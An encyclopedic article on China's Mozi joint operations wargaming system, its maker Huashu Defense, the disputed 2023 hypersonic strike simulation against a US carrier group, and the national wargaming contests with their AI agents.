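# The Mozi joint operations wargaming system and China's AI wargaming contests

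## What the Mozi system is and who makes it

Mozi (墨子联合作战推演系统, the "Mozi joint operations wargaming system") is a Chinese computer wargame that simulates combat in the air, at sea and on land. The Beijing company Huashu Defense (华戍防务) makes it and markets it to military, defence-industry and research users. Mozi is part of the Future Commander (未来指挥官) product family, and China's national wargaming contest uses a public version from that family. The software closely resembles Command: Modern Operations, a commercial game from the Western publisher Matrix Games.

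The Mozi system is named after a philosopher of the Warring States period. *Can “Armchair Strategizing” Secure Victory from a Thousand Miles Away?* (Huang, Xu and Deng, 2026) retells the legend that Mozi and the craftsman Lu Ban fought a mock siege before the palace of the King of Chu in 440 BC, using a belt as the city wall and wooden tablets as weapons. Mozi won nine times, and Chu's siege ladders were no longer a threat. *China's military-civil fusion aids the growth of wargames* (Cociani, 2021) notes that the 2021 national contest was also named after the philosopher.

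### Wargames for training and for analysis

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players, human or machine, make decisions for opposing sides under set rules. The Chinese term for playing one is 兵棋推演, and translators sometimes render its second half, 推演, literally as "deduction". The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC, 中国指挥与控制学会), the society that runs the national contest, sets out the current Chinese vocabulary in its terminology standard *兵棋推演名词术语* (2025). The standard defines a computer wargame as a digital model of the board, pieces and rules of a tabletop wargame.

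A game starts from a scenario (想定), which sets the forces, their positions and aims, the rules and the time limit. Adjudication determines what a player's action achieves, such as whether a missile fired by a ship hits and what damage it does. In a manual game, this is decided by an umpire or a table of results. In a computer game, the engine decides it, and also keeps time and updates the picture of the battlefield.

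CICC separates wargames that teach commanders how to command from wargames that test and improve plans. 謝 (2023), in *美中的科技競爭與兩用技術以「電腦兵棋」為例*, a study from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR), traces the two kinds to different origins. Training games descend from the Prussian Kriegsspiel of the 1820s, which used maps, pieces, dice and result tables. Players learn by making decisions and dealing with the consequences, so exact loss figures matter less. Analytical simulations grew out of operations research, the mathematical study of military problems. The computer plays the scenario many times with fresh random draws (Monte Carlo runs), and analysts compare plans by the average and spread of the results. One playthrough can teach an officer a good deal, but it is weak evidence of which of two plans is better, since a lucky hit may have decided the outcome.

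Armed forces often use separate software for training and research. 周 and 林 (2024) explain in *運用人工智慧技術導入電腦兵棋系統之研究* that Taiwan's military uses the American Joint Theater Level Simulation (JTLS) for decision training in its annual Han Kuang exercise and a different system for research on weapons and tactics. According to 謝, Mozi serves both purposes.

### How the PLA came to computer wargaming

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) may have used wargames effectively in the Korean War, according to Cociani, but the practice disappeared during the Cultural Revolution (1966–76), when Mao Zedong ended professional military education. Chinese simulation work then grew mainly from operations research. Defence-industry bodies founded specialist journals in 1979 and 1989. According to 謝, the research concentrated on the effects of weapon subsystems and on small engagements, which made it a poor basis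 for training commanders or developing joint doctrine.

謝 argues that two events then changed Beijing's priorities. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US forces ran a large computer wargame in Qatar, and the invasion broadly followed the course of the game. In the same year, Taiwan began using JTLS in its own exercises. In 2007 the PLA's National Defense University was told to build a large computer wargame. A prototype reportedly existed by the end of 2010, the Jinan Military Region tried it in an exercise in June 2011, and in 2014 the PLA announced that China had completed its first home-built military system. This chronology rests on Chinese official media, and 謝 reports the announcement without vouching for it. Little public information is available on the system. 謝 infers that it is a training game, because the wish for a Chinese counterpart to JTLS drove the project.

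PLA writers saw wargaming as more than officer training. In *兵棋推演*, 胡 and 罗 (2016), two researchers at the National Defense University, presented it as a decision aid for managing complex systems and drew on the military's experience of developing software and organising exercises. 張 (2026) writes in *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」* that the PLA has concentrated since 2007 on command and control and on wartime decisions under incomplete information.

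Adoption across the force is much more recent. *从手工到智能 我军兵棋系统迈向“人机协同”新阶段*, a state television report carried by the Chinese news site 环球网 in December 2025, covers a gathering in Xuchang, Henan province, where 20 units from the forces and academies demonstrated their wargames. It calls 2025 the first year of large-scale wargaming pilots in the PLA and the People's Armed Police. The dozens of systems on display followed a principle of "one battle, one game", with common standards but rules tailored to each kind of fight. Huashu's product is therefore one of many, and it is separate from the National Defense University's.

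### Huashu Defense and its products

Private suppliers entered this field partly because the PLA could not buy what it wanted abroad. US export controls cover military simulation systems, and China had no hobby market like the one that produced good commercial wargames in the West. 謝 observes that the main Chinese vendors appeared around 2010 and 2014, close to the first test and the announced completion of the National Defense University's system. 謝 conjectures from this that the PLA needed outside technical help, including from firms that could import foreign commercial software as civilian buyers. The timing fits, but 謝 offers no direct evidence.

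Huashu was founded in 2011 and is based in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district. These details come from *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探* (王, 2025), another INDSR study, which draws on company websites and other public material. 王 describes a firm that concentrates on AI and wargaming platforms. Besides Mozi, its main products are a platform for developing agents (programs that play a side) for Mozi, a basic simulation platform, a mission-level wargaming platform and a system for analysing combat capability.

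According to 謝's summary of its product page, Huashu offers the software for researching new operational concepts, evaluating operational and exercise plans, working on simulated opponents, testing tactics, training commanders and studying how to use equipment. The company also says that defence-industry enterprises, military research units and military academies have adopted it, but 謝 cites no contract to support this, and neither 謝 nor 王 names a military unit that bought the system.

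Huashu's ownership remains unclear. 王 gives no shareholders, investors or revenue for the company and mentions no sanctions on it, although the same table records that the United States put another firm, the chip designer Changsha Jingjia Microelectronics, on its Entity List of export restrictions in 2021. The table is a business profile, not a search of sanctions registers, so it does not settle whether Huashu is sanctioned.

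Huashu is easily confused with Huaru (华如科技), the maker of the XSim simulation products. Both companies were founded in 2011, are based in Haidian, and supply wargaming software. Huaru has documented business with the PLA, and in 2024 it was banned from military procurement for three years for bidding violations, according to 王. Neither fact is evidence about Huashu. Huashu's name is also misprinted in the notes of 謝, 周 and 林 as 華戎, with a similar-looking second character.

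The sources use the product names differently. 謝 distinguishes a professional edition for military customers, 墨子·未来指挥官 ("Mozi Future Commander"), from a general edition for enthusiasts and players, 智戎·未来指挥官 ("Zhirong Future Commander"). The product list in 王 and the customer claims on Huashu's website concern the professional Mozi line. 周 and 林 use the name "Mozi: Future Commander" for the contest software. They mention a closed system that the military uses to evaluate plans and study tactics, but they mostly describe the open one, and some of their description draws on Huashu's 2022 release of AI tools under the Mozi name. A feature in their article may therefore belong to either edition.

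### The debt to Command

Command covers combat on land, at sea, in the air and in space, from a fight between two units to a whole campaign. Its database holds the weapons, bases and forces of nearly every major country since the Second World War. Matrix Games also sells a Professional Edition, which adds Monte Carlo runs. 謝 lists the US armed services, Britain's Royal Air Force, the German air force, Boeing and Lockheed Martin among its users.

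謝 calls Future Commander essentially a copy of Command because the interface, map, core functions and logic of operation all match. Its weapons database also builds on DB3000, a database from Command, and 謝 writes that the tutorial scenarios supplied with it are taken directly from Command's scenario files. Huashu described the series as a homage to Command in the May 2021 post announcing its public version. The company also followed Matrix's example in offering a professional and a general edition.

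Such a close resemblance could come from copying, a licence, or imitation with newly written code. 謝 reports that the tutorials and database were copied. The case is stronger for the tutorials, because two teams working independently would be unlikely to write the same lessons. But this is one analyst's inspection, without a published comparison of the files. 謝 does not show that the program code was copied, and a competent team can rebuild an interface and a set of functions without seeing the original source. 謝 also mentions no licence from Matrix, and the word "homage" does not settle whether Huashu had permission.

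周 and 林 write that the Chinese side holds the source code and can extend the system itself, whereas users of Command must ask the publisher for new functions. If that is right, Huashu has more than a repackaged copy of the finished game, but 周 and 林 cite no document for the claim and do not explain where the code came from. They also trace the weapons data to Wikipedia, military periodicals and an American think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. That could fit with 謝's finding if Huashu began with DB3000 and then revised it from open sources, but neither study documents this.

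謝 lists several features that Huashu added and that Command lacks: real-time multiplayer, a chart that lays out missions along a timeline, tools for after-action review (going back over a finished game to examine the decisions in it), and a platform for training AI players. The Taiwanese accounts disagree about multiplayer, since 周 and 林 describe Command as supporting online games too. The AI tools are a clearer departure from Command. 周 and 林 write that Huashu supplies a Python development kit that lets an outside program exchange data and orders with the game. The Windows version is mainly for online players, while the Linux version is mainly for training military AI across many machines. Players in different places can book sessions in online rooms and face human or machine opponents.

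### CICC and military-civil fusion

Huashu partnered with CICC on the public version. CICC, a society founded in September 2012, is formally civilian. It is registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and answers to the China Association for Science and Technology. According to 王, it has more than 13,000 individual members, 209 institutional members, a council of 150, and 46 specialist committees on subjects from simulation to unmanned systems. It publishes journals, awards prizes and holds an annual command-and-control conference. Since 2015, the conference has run alongside a military technology fair in Beijing.

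Its ties to the PLA are close and well documented. PLA Unit 93216, which 王 identifies as an air force research unit for network communications, chairs the council. Departments of the PLA's then General Staff and General Armament Department helped sponsor the first conference in 2013. The PLA Army Arms University (陆军兵种大学) proposed 中国指挥与控制学会's terminology standard and led the drafting group, which included other PLA schools, a civilian university and a company.

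王 treats CICC as an instrument of military-civil fusion, the Chinese state policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work. Xi Jinping raised the slogan when he became party leader in 2012 and later made it a national strategy. It is meant to let the PLA absorb civilian technology and to remove barriers between the military and civilian industries. Societies such as CICC help by bringing together officers, state arms groups, academics and private companies.

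Huashu and Huaru both sat on CICC's council as of August 2025. 王 reasons that private firms with such seats must already have worked closely with the PLA, and that they learn of its technical needs early enough to gain an advantage in procurement. The seat is good evidence that Huashu has regular access to PLA bodies, but weaker evidence of sales, because 王 does not connect Huashu's membership to any contract.

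The public version is the most visible result of the partnership. Huashu announced it in May 2021 as a joint product with CICC for popular education in national defence. According to 謝, Future Commander had been the sole platform of CICC's national contest since 2019. Huashu's consumer business sets it apart from the other main Chinese suppliers, which sell to the military and defence research institutes and whose products do not suit a mass market. Cociani connects the growth of the contests to military-civil fusion and public defence education, and adds that wargames give the PLA a way to experiment with AI and recruit young graduates.

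## How Mozi computes a battle, and the 2023 carrier-strike study

A computer wargame like Mozi advances a battle in short steps of simulated time. In each step the software collects both sides' orders, calculates what they achieve and sends each side an updated picture. CICC's *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), a design standard for wargames that accept AI players, sets out this cycle in detail. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation proposed it, and the standard's sample code belongs to a land-combat game, so it is a guide to Chinese practice in general rather than to Mozi specifically. Details specific to Mozi come from Huashu's package for AI developers and from a 2023 paper by researchers at North University of China, in Taiyuan, who used Mozi to simulate a missile attack on an American aircraft carrier and its escorts.

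### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a missile battery on the coast attacks a destroyer. The scenario places both on the map, and the database supplies the missile's speed, range and hit rate, along with what the ship's radar can detect and how much damage the ship can take. The North University paper, *Design and Analysis of Warship Strike Strategy Based on Mozi System*, shows some of these values in use. Wang Guoyan and colleagues chose targets, launch times and salvo sizes according to the missiles' hit rate and the enemy ships' damage points, which measure how much damage each ship can take.

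A human player gives orders with a mouse, while an agent sends them as code. One demonstration in HSFW's *moziai*, Huashu's Python package for Mozi agents, pits drones against tanks. Under CICC's standard, the engine checks each order against the rules before it calculates any effects, so a launcher with no missiles left cannot fire. When agents train against each other, all sides choose their orders before the engine processes them together, so no side can respond to another's move within the same step.

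In a naval game, the engine also moves every unit as far as its speed allows and calculates which units can detect which others. CICC requires separate pictures for the two sides and for the director who runs the game, so the battery can act only on what its own side's sensors have found. Detection matters a great deal in a long-range attack because, with a generous sensor model, the attacker can keep track of a target that a real force might have lost.

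Once the battery fires, the destroyer has to detect the missiles, react and shoot them down. *Evaluation of anti-air self-defense performance of warship based on discrete sequence*, a Chinese study of ship defence, found that a missile's speed helped it get through more than its diameter or direction of attack did. For the defender, reaction time and the success rate of a single interception mattered, and they mattered more against faster missiles. The study does not concern Mozi, but the same reasoning applies to any such model.

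In a hypothetical example, a ship detects a missile 100 km away, needs 10 seconds to react and takes 20 seconds over each attempt to intercept. It has time for four attempts against a missile flying at 1 km per second. If each attempt succeeds half the time, one missile in 16 gets through. At 3 km per second, the ship has time for only one attempt, and half the missiles get through.

For each missile that survives, the engine draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts a hit if the number is below the chance of a hit. If that chance is 0.8, for example, a draw of 0.35 is a hit. In a damage-point system, each hit takes away some of the ship's points, and the ship sinks when none remain. The abstract of the North University paper does not give Mozi's formulas for relating hits to damage points.

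The cycle repeats until the game meets its end condition. CICC's standard suggests a score made up of points for captured positions, surviving units and combat, along with the winning margin. Researchers can ignore the score and count whatever interests them, such as ships sunk or missiles used. The software also stores the starting situation, the orders and the engine's rulings with their times, so users can replay the game exactly.

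### Why one run is an anecdote

Some wargames calculate combat without any randomness. 謝 writes that commercial games usually use fixed kill rates or Lanchester's laws, First World War-era equations that relate each side's losses to its opponent's strength. In the simplest version for aimed fire, if ten ships fight six of equal quality to the finish, eight always survive, since the square root of 10² − 6² is 8. Replaying the battle gives the same result, so an analyst cannot learn how widely outcomes might vary.

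Random draws restore that variation, but they also let a lucky hit decide any single game. CICC's standard lets users set the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. Users should be able to reproduce a battle by keeping the same seed and orders, or get a different battle from the same starting position by changing the seed.

Monte Carlo runs use a new seed each time, and the random error in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If a plan sinks its target in about half of all games, 20 runs estimate that rate with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 11 percentage points. That error is too large to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one. With 2,000 runs, it falls to about one point.

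Such repetition is easy when no person has to play. CICC's standard includes a mode for training agents that runs the whole game in memory without graphics, and HSFW recommends only an ordinary desktop computer with 8 GB of memory for using its package. 謝 concludes that the professional edition of Mozi can run unattended Monte Carlo batches, as Command's Professional Edition can. The evidence is the North University study, which reported averages over repeated battles.

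### The attack on the carrier group

The study became known abroad through the South China Morning Post article *Chinese scientists war-game hypersonic strike on US carrier group*, in which the reporter, Chen, described it as the first published simulation of its kind. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Test and Measurement Technology*. Chen names Cao Hongsong as the team's leader, while 謝 cites Wang Guoyan as first author. Chen writes only that the team used a mainstream Chinese military wargame platform, which the paper's abstract identifies as Mozi.

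In the scenario, US warships keep approaching an island that China claims in the South China Sea, despite repeated warnings. The fleet consists of the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, a cruiser and four destroyers. Together they carry 264 air-defence missiles, including the SM-3, which destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them. The Chinese side has two types of hypersonic missile, with top speeds of Mach 11. The cheaper type has a range of 2,000 km and an 80% chance of hitting its target. The other has twice the range and a 90% chance of hitting. Either type can sink a large warship with one or two hits.

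According to Chen, the attack came in three waves. The first was eight of the cheaper missiles, meant to draw out the fleet's interceptors. The second was eight of the more accurate missiles, four aimed at the carrier and four at the destroyers, plus two cheaper ones aimed at the cruiser. The Chinese side then checked which ships were still afloat and fired six more of the cheaper missiles at them, for a total of 24. The researchers ran the battle 20 times, and on average 5.6 of the six ships sank.

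The abstract describes the same plan of breaking through, attacking and then firing again at the survivors, but gives an average of 14.4 missiles to sink the fleet with sensible timing and salvo sizes. It does not define this average or include the figures of 24 missiles and 5.6 ships. The 14.4 might be the number of missiles that got past the defences, which would be 60% of the 24 fired, or the number used up before the fleet was lost. It therefore can't be assumed to correct the 24.

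### Working through the numbers

An average of 5.6 ships sunk per battle over 20 battles means that 112 of 120 ships sank and eight survived. Those eight could have been spread over as many as eight battles or as few as two, so the whole fleet sank in 12 to 18 of the battles. The researchers wrote that the carrier group could be "destroyed with certainty", but by their own figures at least one ship survived in at least two of the 20 battles.

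The standard error of the average also depends on how the survivors were spread across the battles. It is about 0.11 ships if no battle had more than one survivor, and about 0.31 if all the survivors came from two battles. Either way, 20 runs are enough to establish that this scenario, with these inputs, usually ends in disaster for the US fleet, though they don't test whether the inputs are right.

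A simplified model shows the difference. Four missiles attack each of the six ships, and each missile independently has a probability p of getting past the defences and hitting. If one hit sinks a ship, the expected losses are 6 × (1 − (1 − p)⁴). The last column of the table gives the expected losses if sinking a ship takes two hits.

| Chance that each missile hits | Ships sunk, if one hit is enough | Ships sunk, if it takes two |
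|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.99 | 5.84 |
| 0.5 | 5.63 | 4.13 |
| 0.3 | 4.56 | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 0.31 |

Lowering the hit chance from 0.8 to 0.3 saves about one and a half ships if one hit sinks a ship, and almost four if it takes two. If an analyst enters 0.8 when the true figure is 0.3, repeating the battle a million times won't reveal the mistake and will only produce 5.99 more precisely.

In the one-hit version, Cao's average of 5.6 corresponds to a hit chance of about 0.49. The study's missiles had an average hit chance of 0.83 before any defence, which implies that the fleet stopped about two in five. If it stopped four in five, the expected losses would fall to 3.1 ships. The study's attack plan was more elaborate, with unequal salvos and a wave meant partly as bait, but its result must also depend heavily on how well the defences work. Their effectiveness is the least known quantity,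 since, as Chen notes, there is no record of an SM-3 shooting down a hypersonic weapon.

Most of the destruction happened in the final wave. Chen reports that four ships were still afloat after the second wave, so the first 18 missiles had sunk two, and the last six must account for 3.6 more. If the attackers aimed two missiles at each of two ships and one at each of the others, each missile would need a hit chance of about 0.83, even if one hit were enough to sink a ship. That is slightly above the cheaper missile's rated hit chance with no defence. Perhaps the fleet's defences had all but collapsed by then. Ships damaged earlier may also have sunk later without another hit, or the attackers may have fired one missile at a time and moved on once a target sank.

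A collapse of the defences would fit the purpose of the first wave, but accounts of that wave differ. Chen writes that it depleted the fleet's SM-3s, while Asia Times writes that it depleted all 264 interceptors, which would mean 33 for each of the eight incoming missiles. Chen's version is easier to believe. It leaves open how many SM-3s the fleet carried and whether its other interceptors could intercept a missile at Mach 11.

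### Objections to the study

Cao answered the charge of wishful thinking by saying that the team had been "lenient with the enemy and strict with oneself". The researchers denied the Chinese side its spy satellites, limited its missiles and credited the SM-3 with an ability it has never demonstrated. These are real concessions, but they do not address the Chinese missiles' hit rates, which do not come from any public test record.

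Chinese experts were less critical of those rates than some coverage suggested. Asia Business Daily's *Wargame Results Show Hypersonic Missiles Can Defeat US Advanced Carrier Strike Group* reported that military experts in China had questioned the accuracy of the data. But in Chen's article, an anonymous aerospace engineer in Beijing said the conclusions could be wrong if the missile data were far from reality, and other experts told Chen that the performance figures looked reliable. The researchers cautioned that terrain, weather and other unforeseen factors could change how the missiles perform.

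The study's figures are also hard to check against a particular weapon. Asia Times identifies the two missiles as most likely the DF-17 and the DF-27. Published estimates of the DF-17's range, from 1,800 to 2,500 km, fit the study, but the Pentagon has put the DF-27's range at 5,000 to 8,000 km, well above the study's 4,000 km.

Finding the fleet may be harder than hitting it. Without satellites, the simulated Chinese forces relied on a surveillance network at sea. Asia Times, drawing on work by Felix Chang of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes several weaknesses in such a network. Stations that listen for ships' radio signals work poorly in bad weather and heavy civilian traffic. Long-range land radars are imprecise, and the more dependable coastal radars reach only about 200 to 250 km.

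Precision matters because ships move while the missile is in flight. Even at its top speed, a missile fired from 4,000 km away takes roughly 20 minutes to arrive, and a ship doing 30 knots covers nearly 19 km in that time. Giving up satellites was a severe handicap only if the simulation reproduced the errors of the sensors that replaced them, and neither Chen nor the abstract explains how the simulation handled those errors.

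The most direct challenge came from a Taiwanese wargaming expert's test of the attack, which the news outlet ETtoday reported in July 2023. 謝 cites this report and concludes that the result could come close to Cao's only under conditions extremely unfavourable to the US side. 謝 considers the scenario plainly unreasonable, despite North University's long experience with Mozi. 謝 does not list the conditions or name the software used in the test.

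Hsieh (謝) knows the subject well. *The Unparalleled Shield in the Indo-Pacific*, which Hsieh wrote in English, used mathematical models and then the professional version of Command to analyse how advanced destroyers cope with mass missile attacks. The criticism is therefore worth taking seriously, but without the settings nobody can say which assumption was at fault.

Cao's claim to have been strict and 謝's claim that the conditions were lopsided could both be true, because a scenario can deny one side its satellites and still give the other side's defences too little chance to work. With the scenario file, the database version and the random seeds, other Mozi users could repeat the 20 battles and change one assumption at a time, which would help considerably to settle the dispute. For now, the study is good evidence that researchers at a university with close defence ties used Mozi to compare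 ways of attacking a US carrier group, but weak evidence about what would happen to a real one.

### A simulation that the Chinese ship lost

A later Chinese simulation had the opposite result, with ten American LRASM anti-ship missiles sinking a Type 055, one of China's most capable surface warships. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal examine it in *The Humble Brag*, a 2025 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. The ship's electronic warfare disabled the missiles' radar and satellite guidance, but their heat-seeking sensors still found the target. The simulation left out the ship's guns, interceptor missiles and air support. As with Cao's study, the choice of which defences to model largely explains who won. RUSI suggests that the narrow scope suited the institute behind the work, the North China Institute of Computing Technology, whose state-owned parent company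 makes electronic warfare equipment. The commentary does not name the software or mention Mozi, and the institute builds its own military models, so there is no reason to count this simulation as another use of Mozi.

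## The national wargaming contests and their AI players

The National Wargaming Competition (全国兵棋推演大赛), also known as the Mozi Cup, is an annual Chinese contest in which students, researchers and company staff fight simulated battles against each other and AI agents. CICC first held it in 2017, four years after a smaller contest for Beijing's universities began. The national defence education office supports it, and the organisers present it as public education. Beijing Institute of Technology's call for entries to the 2023 Beijing–Tianjin round, *关于组织2023年第七届全国兵棋推演大赛“北理杯”京津分赛区比赛通知* (2023), also lists faster use of AI in military command-and-control systems as one of the contest's purposes.

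### From regional rounds to the national final

The Beijing–Tianjin round was open to mainland Chinese citizens from military and civilian universities, research institutes and companies. Teams had up to three members and two advisers. They registered in June, played two online stages in July and August, and met at the Beijing Institute of Technology for the final in September. The best teams went on to the national contest.

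The round had three events, all on Huashu's Mozi Future Commander. Individuals played against an agent as a selection test, teams played each other in the main event, and agents played other agents. Each pair of opponents played twice, swapping the red and blue sides, so nobody could win a pairing just because the scenario favoured one side. Entrants in the agent event had to write their programs independently and submit design documents. Between games they had up to ten minutes to change the code or its settings, so an agent may have won partly because its programmer spotted an opponent's habit and adjusted the program.

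Beijing Institute of Technology counts nearly 100,000 participations in the first six contests, or about 17,000 a year, including repeat entrants. Beijing University of Chemical Technology's *Students from the College of Information Science and Technology won the National Championship* (2025) gives about 23,000 participants from 25 provinces for the ninth contest, in 2025. The university does not say whether this figure covers one year or all nine, but one year fits the earlier total much better.

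Dong Wang describes the scenario of the 2024 final in *Wargaming Design for Cyber Warfare*. It was set in a European war in October 2028, in which a western alliance strikes first after a buffer state leans towards "R-State". Each side had three players, including an overall commander, and fought over two and a half hours of simulated time. The designers gave every weapon a points value and kept the two sides' totals within 1.5% of each other. Players gained points for destroying key targets and lost points for their own losses, but personnel casualties did not count. Training an agent on that score would reward it for protecting crews only when doing so saved their equipment.

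Future Commander was the contest's only platform from 2019, but by 2025 the organisers had again divided the contest among several programs, as Wang's list of that year's events shows. 謝 writes that they have also used products from three other companies, including a land-combat game on a hexagonal map.

| 2025 event | Software |
|---|---|
| People against people, joint operations | Mozi Future Commander |
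| Mixed human-machine teams, joint operations | Lingyi |
| Air-combat algorithms | Zhikong |
| Urban-combat algorithms | Chengchi Gonglue |
| Long-range strike, using large AI models | Juesheng Qianli |
| Historical board games | "Red Classics" |

Huashu kept the main event for human players, but all four AI events ran on other software, so a win in one of them in 2025 is not evidence of how well agents perform on Mozi. The state television report on the PLA's wargaming pilots also says there were six events at that year's final, held in Suzhou in early December, and that the manual games were new.

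North University of China, which published the carrier-strike study, was the most successful entrant in the contest's early years. 謝 credits its players with six consecutive titles as of 2023, which would mean every contest up to then, but does not specify the event. The university also helps to organise the national contest and holds Shanxi province's round on Mozi each year, so its players have unusually long practice with the software, which may partly explain their titles.

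### How an agent plays

At each step of the game, an agent receives its own side's picture of the battle and returns a list of orders. CICC's design standard of November 2025 sets the format. At the start, the agent learns the scenario, its side and its role. Each order identifies a unit, a type of action, a target and details such as speed or weight of fire. For the coastal battery in the earlier example, an order might consist of the battery's number, "attack", the destroyer's number and a salvo of four missiles. The standard's examples of actions for land combat include moving, shooting, boarding vehicles, jamming, laying mines and capturing positions.

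The drafters of the standard included a test and training base of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and a research academy of the state electronics group CETC. Huashu was not among them, so the format in its Python package for Mozi may differ from the standard.

The simplest kind of agent follows written rules. A programmer might tell it to fire four missiles if a destroyer is within range and the battery is loaded, and otherwise to stay hidden. Larger agents arrange hundreds of such rules in a behaviour tree, a branching chart that the program works through at every step. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, found that most contest agents were of this type, because programmers could write down what good human players do without collecting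 much data. Such an agent is easy to inspect, but it plays no better than the people who supplied its rules and copes badly with situations they did not foresee.

Reinforcement learning replaces the written rules with trial and error. The agent plays many games, usually against copies of itself, and adjusts its choices to raise a numerical reward. Yin and colleagues note that wargames do not come with a ready-made reward, so defining one is among a developer's first jobs. CICC's training interface, for example, returns only the new picture of the game and whether the game has ended at each step.

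An agent rewarded only with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss learns nothing until the game ends. A developer can instead give it points during the game, say 100 for sinking a destroyer and minus 5 for each missile fired. The agent then learns faster, but it learns whatever the points encourage. If firing missiles carries no penalty, it may fire them all at the first ship it sees and have none left for the carrier.

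Many developers combine the two methods. Yin and colleagues describe agents that use rules for the opening, when units are moving into position and there is little feedback, and learning for the fighting that follows. The agent 破晓星辰 ("Dawn Stars"), from an academy of the People's Armed Police, instead starts from a library of human tactics and improves them with a search method modelled on the behaviour of ants or wolves.

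Language models are the newest kind of player. CICC's standard requires the game to give them a written description of the battle and a simplified map image, and to convert their written answers into orders. The sample kit has connectors for the American model families GPT and LLaMA, and tools for further training on wargame records. A language model starts with general knowledge about ships and tactics, so it can play a scenario without first practising it thousands of times.

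The model is also slow, so the standard lets it answer while the game continues. If a model takes 20 seconds to reply in a game that runs in real time, a missile flying at 1 km per second covers 20 km before the order arrives. The model therefore needs either a faster program to handle urgent defence or rules for when its orders go out of date. Translating its instructions into game orders adds another risk, because "hold the northern group back" could mean several different sets of orders.

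### Why wargames are harder than Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players between 2015 and 2017, and China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* describes those victories as an inspiration for the PLA's work on AI wargaming. But Go is in some ways easy for a machine, because both players see the whole board, the same move always has the same effect, and the two sides have the same pieces.

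A wargame hides much of the board from its players. Yin and colleagues measure this hidden information by counting the situations that a player cannot tell apart. The number is one in Go and averages about 1,000 in two-player poker, although poker has far fewer possible positions. In a wargame, an empty patch of sea on the screen might hold nothing, a fishing boat or a submarine, and a good order has to make sense in all three cases.

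Games also last much longer. A Go player makes about 150 decisions, while a wargame takes thousands. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ for every step, so the agent tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a win 150 steps away counts for 22% of its value when the agent chooses its first move. A win 2,000 steps away counts for about two billionths, so it has almost no effect on that choice. Moving γ closer to 1 gives the distant win more weight, but the agent then has to work out which of 2,000 decisions led to a single result.

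The land games that Yin and colleagues describe use dice to settle each attack, and lost units do not return. An agent may therefore lose after a sound order or win after a foolish one, so it needs many more games to learn which orders are sound than it would if luck played no part.

In a typical scenario, red has fewer forces but better reconnaissance, while blue has more tanks. This difference makes self-play harder than in Go, where an agent and its copy face nearly the same task. If blue wins almost every training game, red has few successes to learn from. Coordinating units is also difficult because a ship may need an hour to reach its station while a launcher fires in seconds, and most methods for training teams of agents assume that all actions take equally long.

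When Yin and colleagues finished the survey in 2021, they knew of no wargame research that had solved the problems of luck and unequal sides. The learning agents they cite had succeeded mainly in small, symmetrical battles between a few armoured vehicles. Computing power was another limit, since DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II used 50,400 ordinary processors and more than 200 specialised AI chips, far more than a student team could afford. The survey's account of what agents could do is out of date because it predates agents built on today's language models. The difficulties it describes still apply to any player.

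### The matches and the software behind them

The best-known match took place in September 2017 at the PLA National Defense University's Joint Operations Academy. CICC co-sponsored a forum there on AI and wargaming, where the Institute of Automation presented its agent Prophet 1.0 (先知). Prophet beat human teams seven games to one without human help, according to China Brief, and in December it beat leading teams three to one. The next year, universities, institutes and companies tested their own agents in a contest titled "Prophet · Battle Sage".

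| Agent | Date | Opponents | Result | Huashu software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet 1.0 | September 2017 | Human teams | Won 7–1 | Unconfirmed, probably not |
| Prophet 1.0 | December 2017 | Leading human teams | Won 3–1 | Unconfirmed, probably not |
| Xiao Yi (小奕) | April 2018 | Players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University | Won 6–2 | No |
| War Skull (战颅) | 2019 and 2020 | Other agents | Reported winner both years | Probably |

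Prophet's link to Mozi is uncertain because two accounts are hard to reconcile. 謝 describes Prophet as the AI for Mozi Future Commander and cites a Chinese Academy of Sciences page from December 2018. China Brief does not name the wargaming software, but reports that the organisers planned to move from simpler land battles to sea, air and cyber warfare. That sounds more like a land game than Mozi, which already covered all three main services. The Institute of Automation also runs its own wargaming platform. Both accounts could be right if the institute connected a later version of Prophet to Mozi, since 謝 mentions a version 2.0. Either way, the 2017 scores are poor evidence of how agents perform on Huashu's software.

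War Skull, built by the National University of Defense Technology's College of Systems Engineering, has a better claim. 謝 reports that it won the machine-against-machine event at the third and fourth national contests. Future Commander was the only platform used in those years, so War Skull very likely won on it. But 謝 gives no scores, does not name the defeated agents, and cites a 2021 news article headlined with the question of whether War Skull far surpasses AlphaGo.

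Xiao Yi belonged to a separate competition run by the Chinese Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops rockets and missiles. That competition and its platform were called Juesheng Qianli (决胜千里), and the long-range strike event at the 2025 national contest used software of the same name. The 2025 software may be derived from the earlier platform, but the shared name is the only evidence.

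In 2020, the AI agent Interstellar Commander (星际指挥官) beat Chinese professional players at StarCraft II, a commercial video game. The matches had no connection to Huashu.

### How much a win proves

Short matches leave a lot to chance. If Prophet and its opponents had been equally strong, Prophet would have had about a 3.5% chance of winning at least seven of eight games. The 7–1 score is therefore decent evidence that Prophet was the better player on the day, but it is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about 47% to more than 99%. The 3–1 score is much weaker evidence, because an equal player would do at least that well in 31% of four-game matches. An equal player would match or beat Xiao Yi's 6–2 score in 14% of eight-game matches.

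The significance of these wins also depends on who lost. Neither of Prophet's scores comes with the names or ranks of the human players, and Xiao Yi's opponents came from a research academy and a civilian university. Playing the game and commanding take different skills, so even a contest champion might be a poor stand-in for an experienced staff officer.

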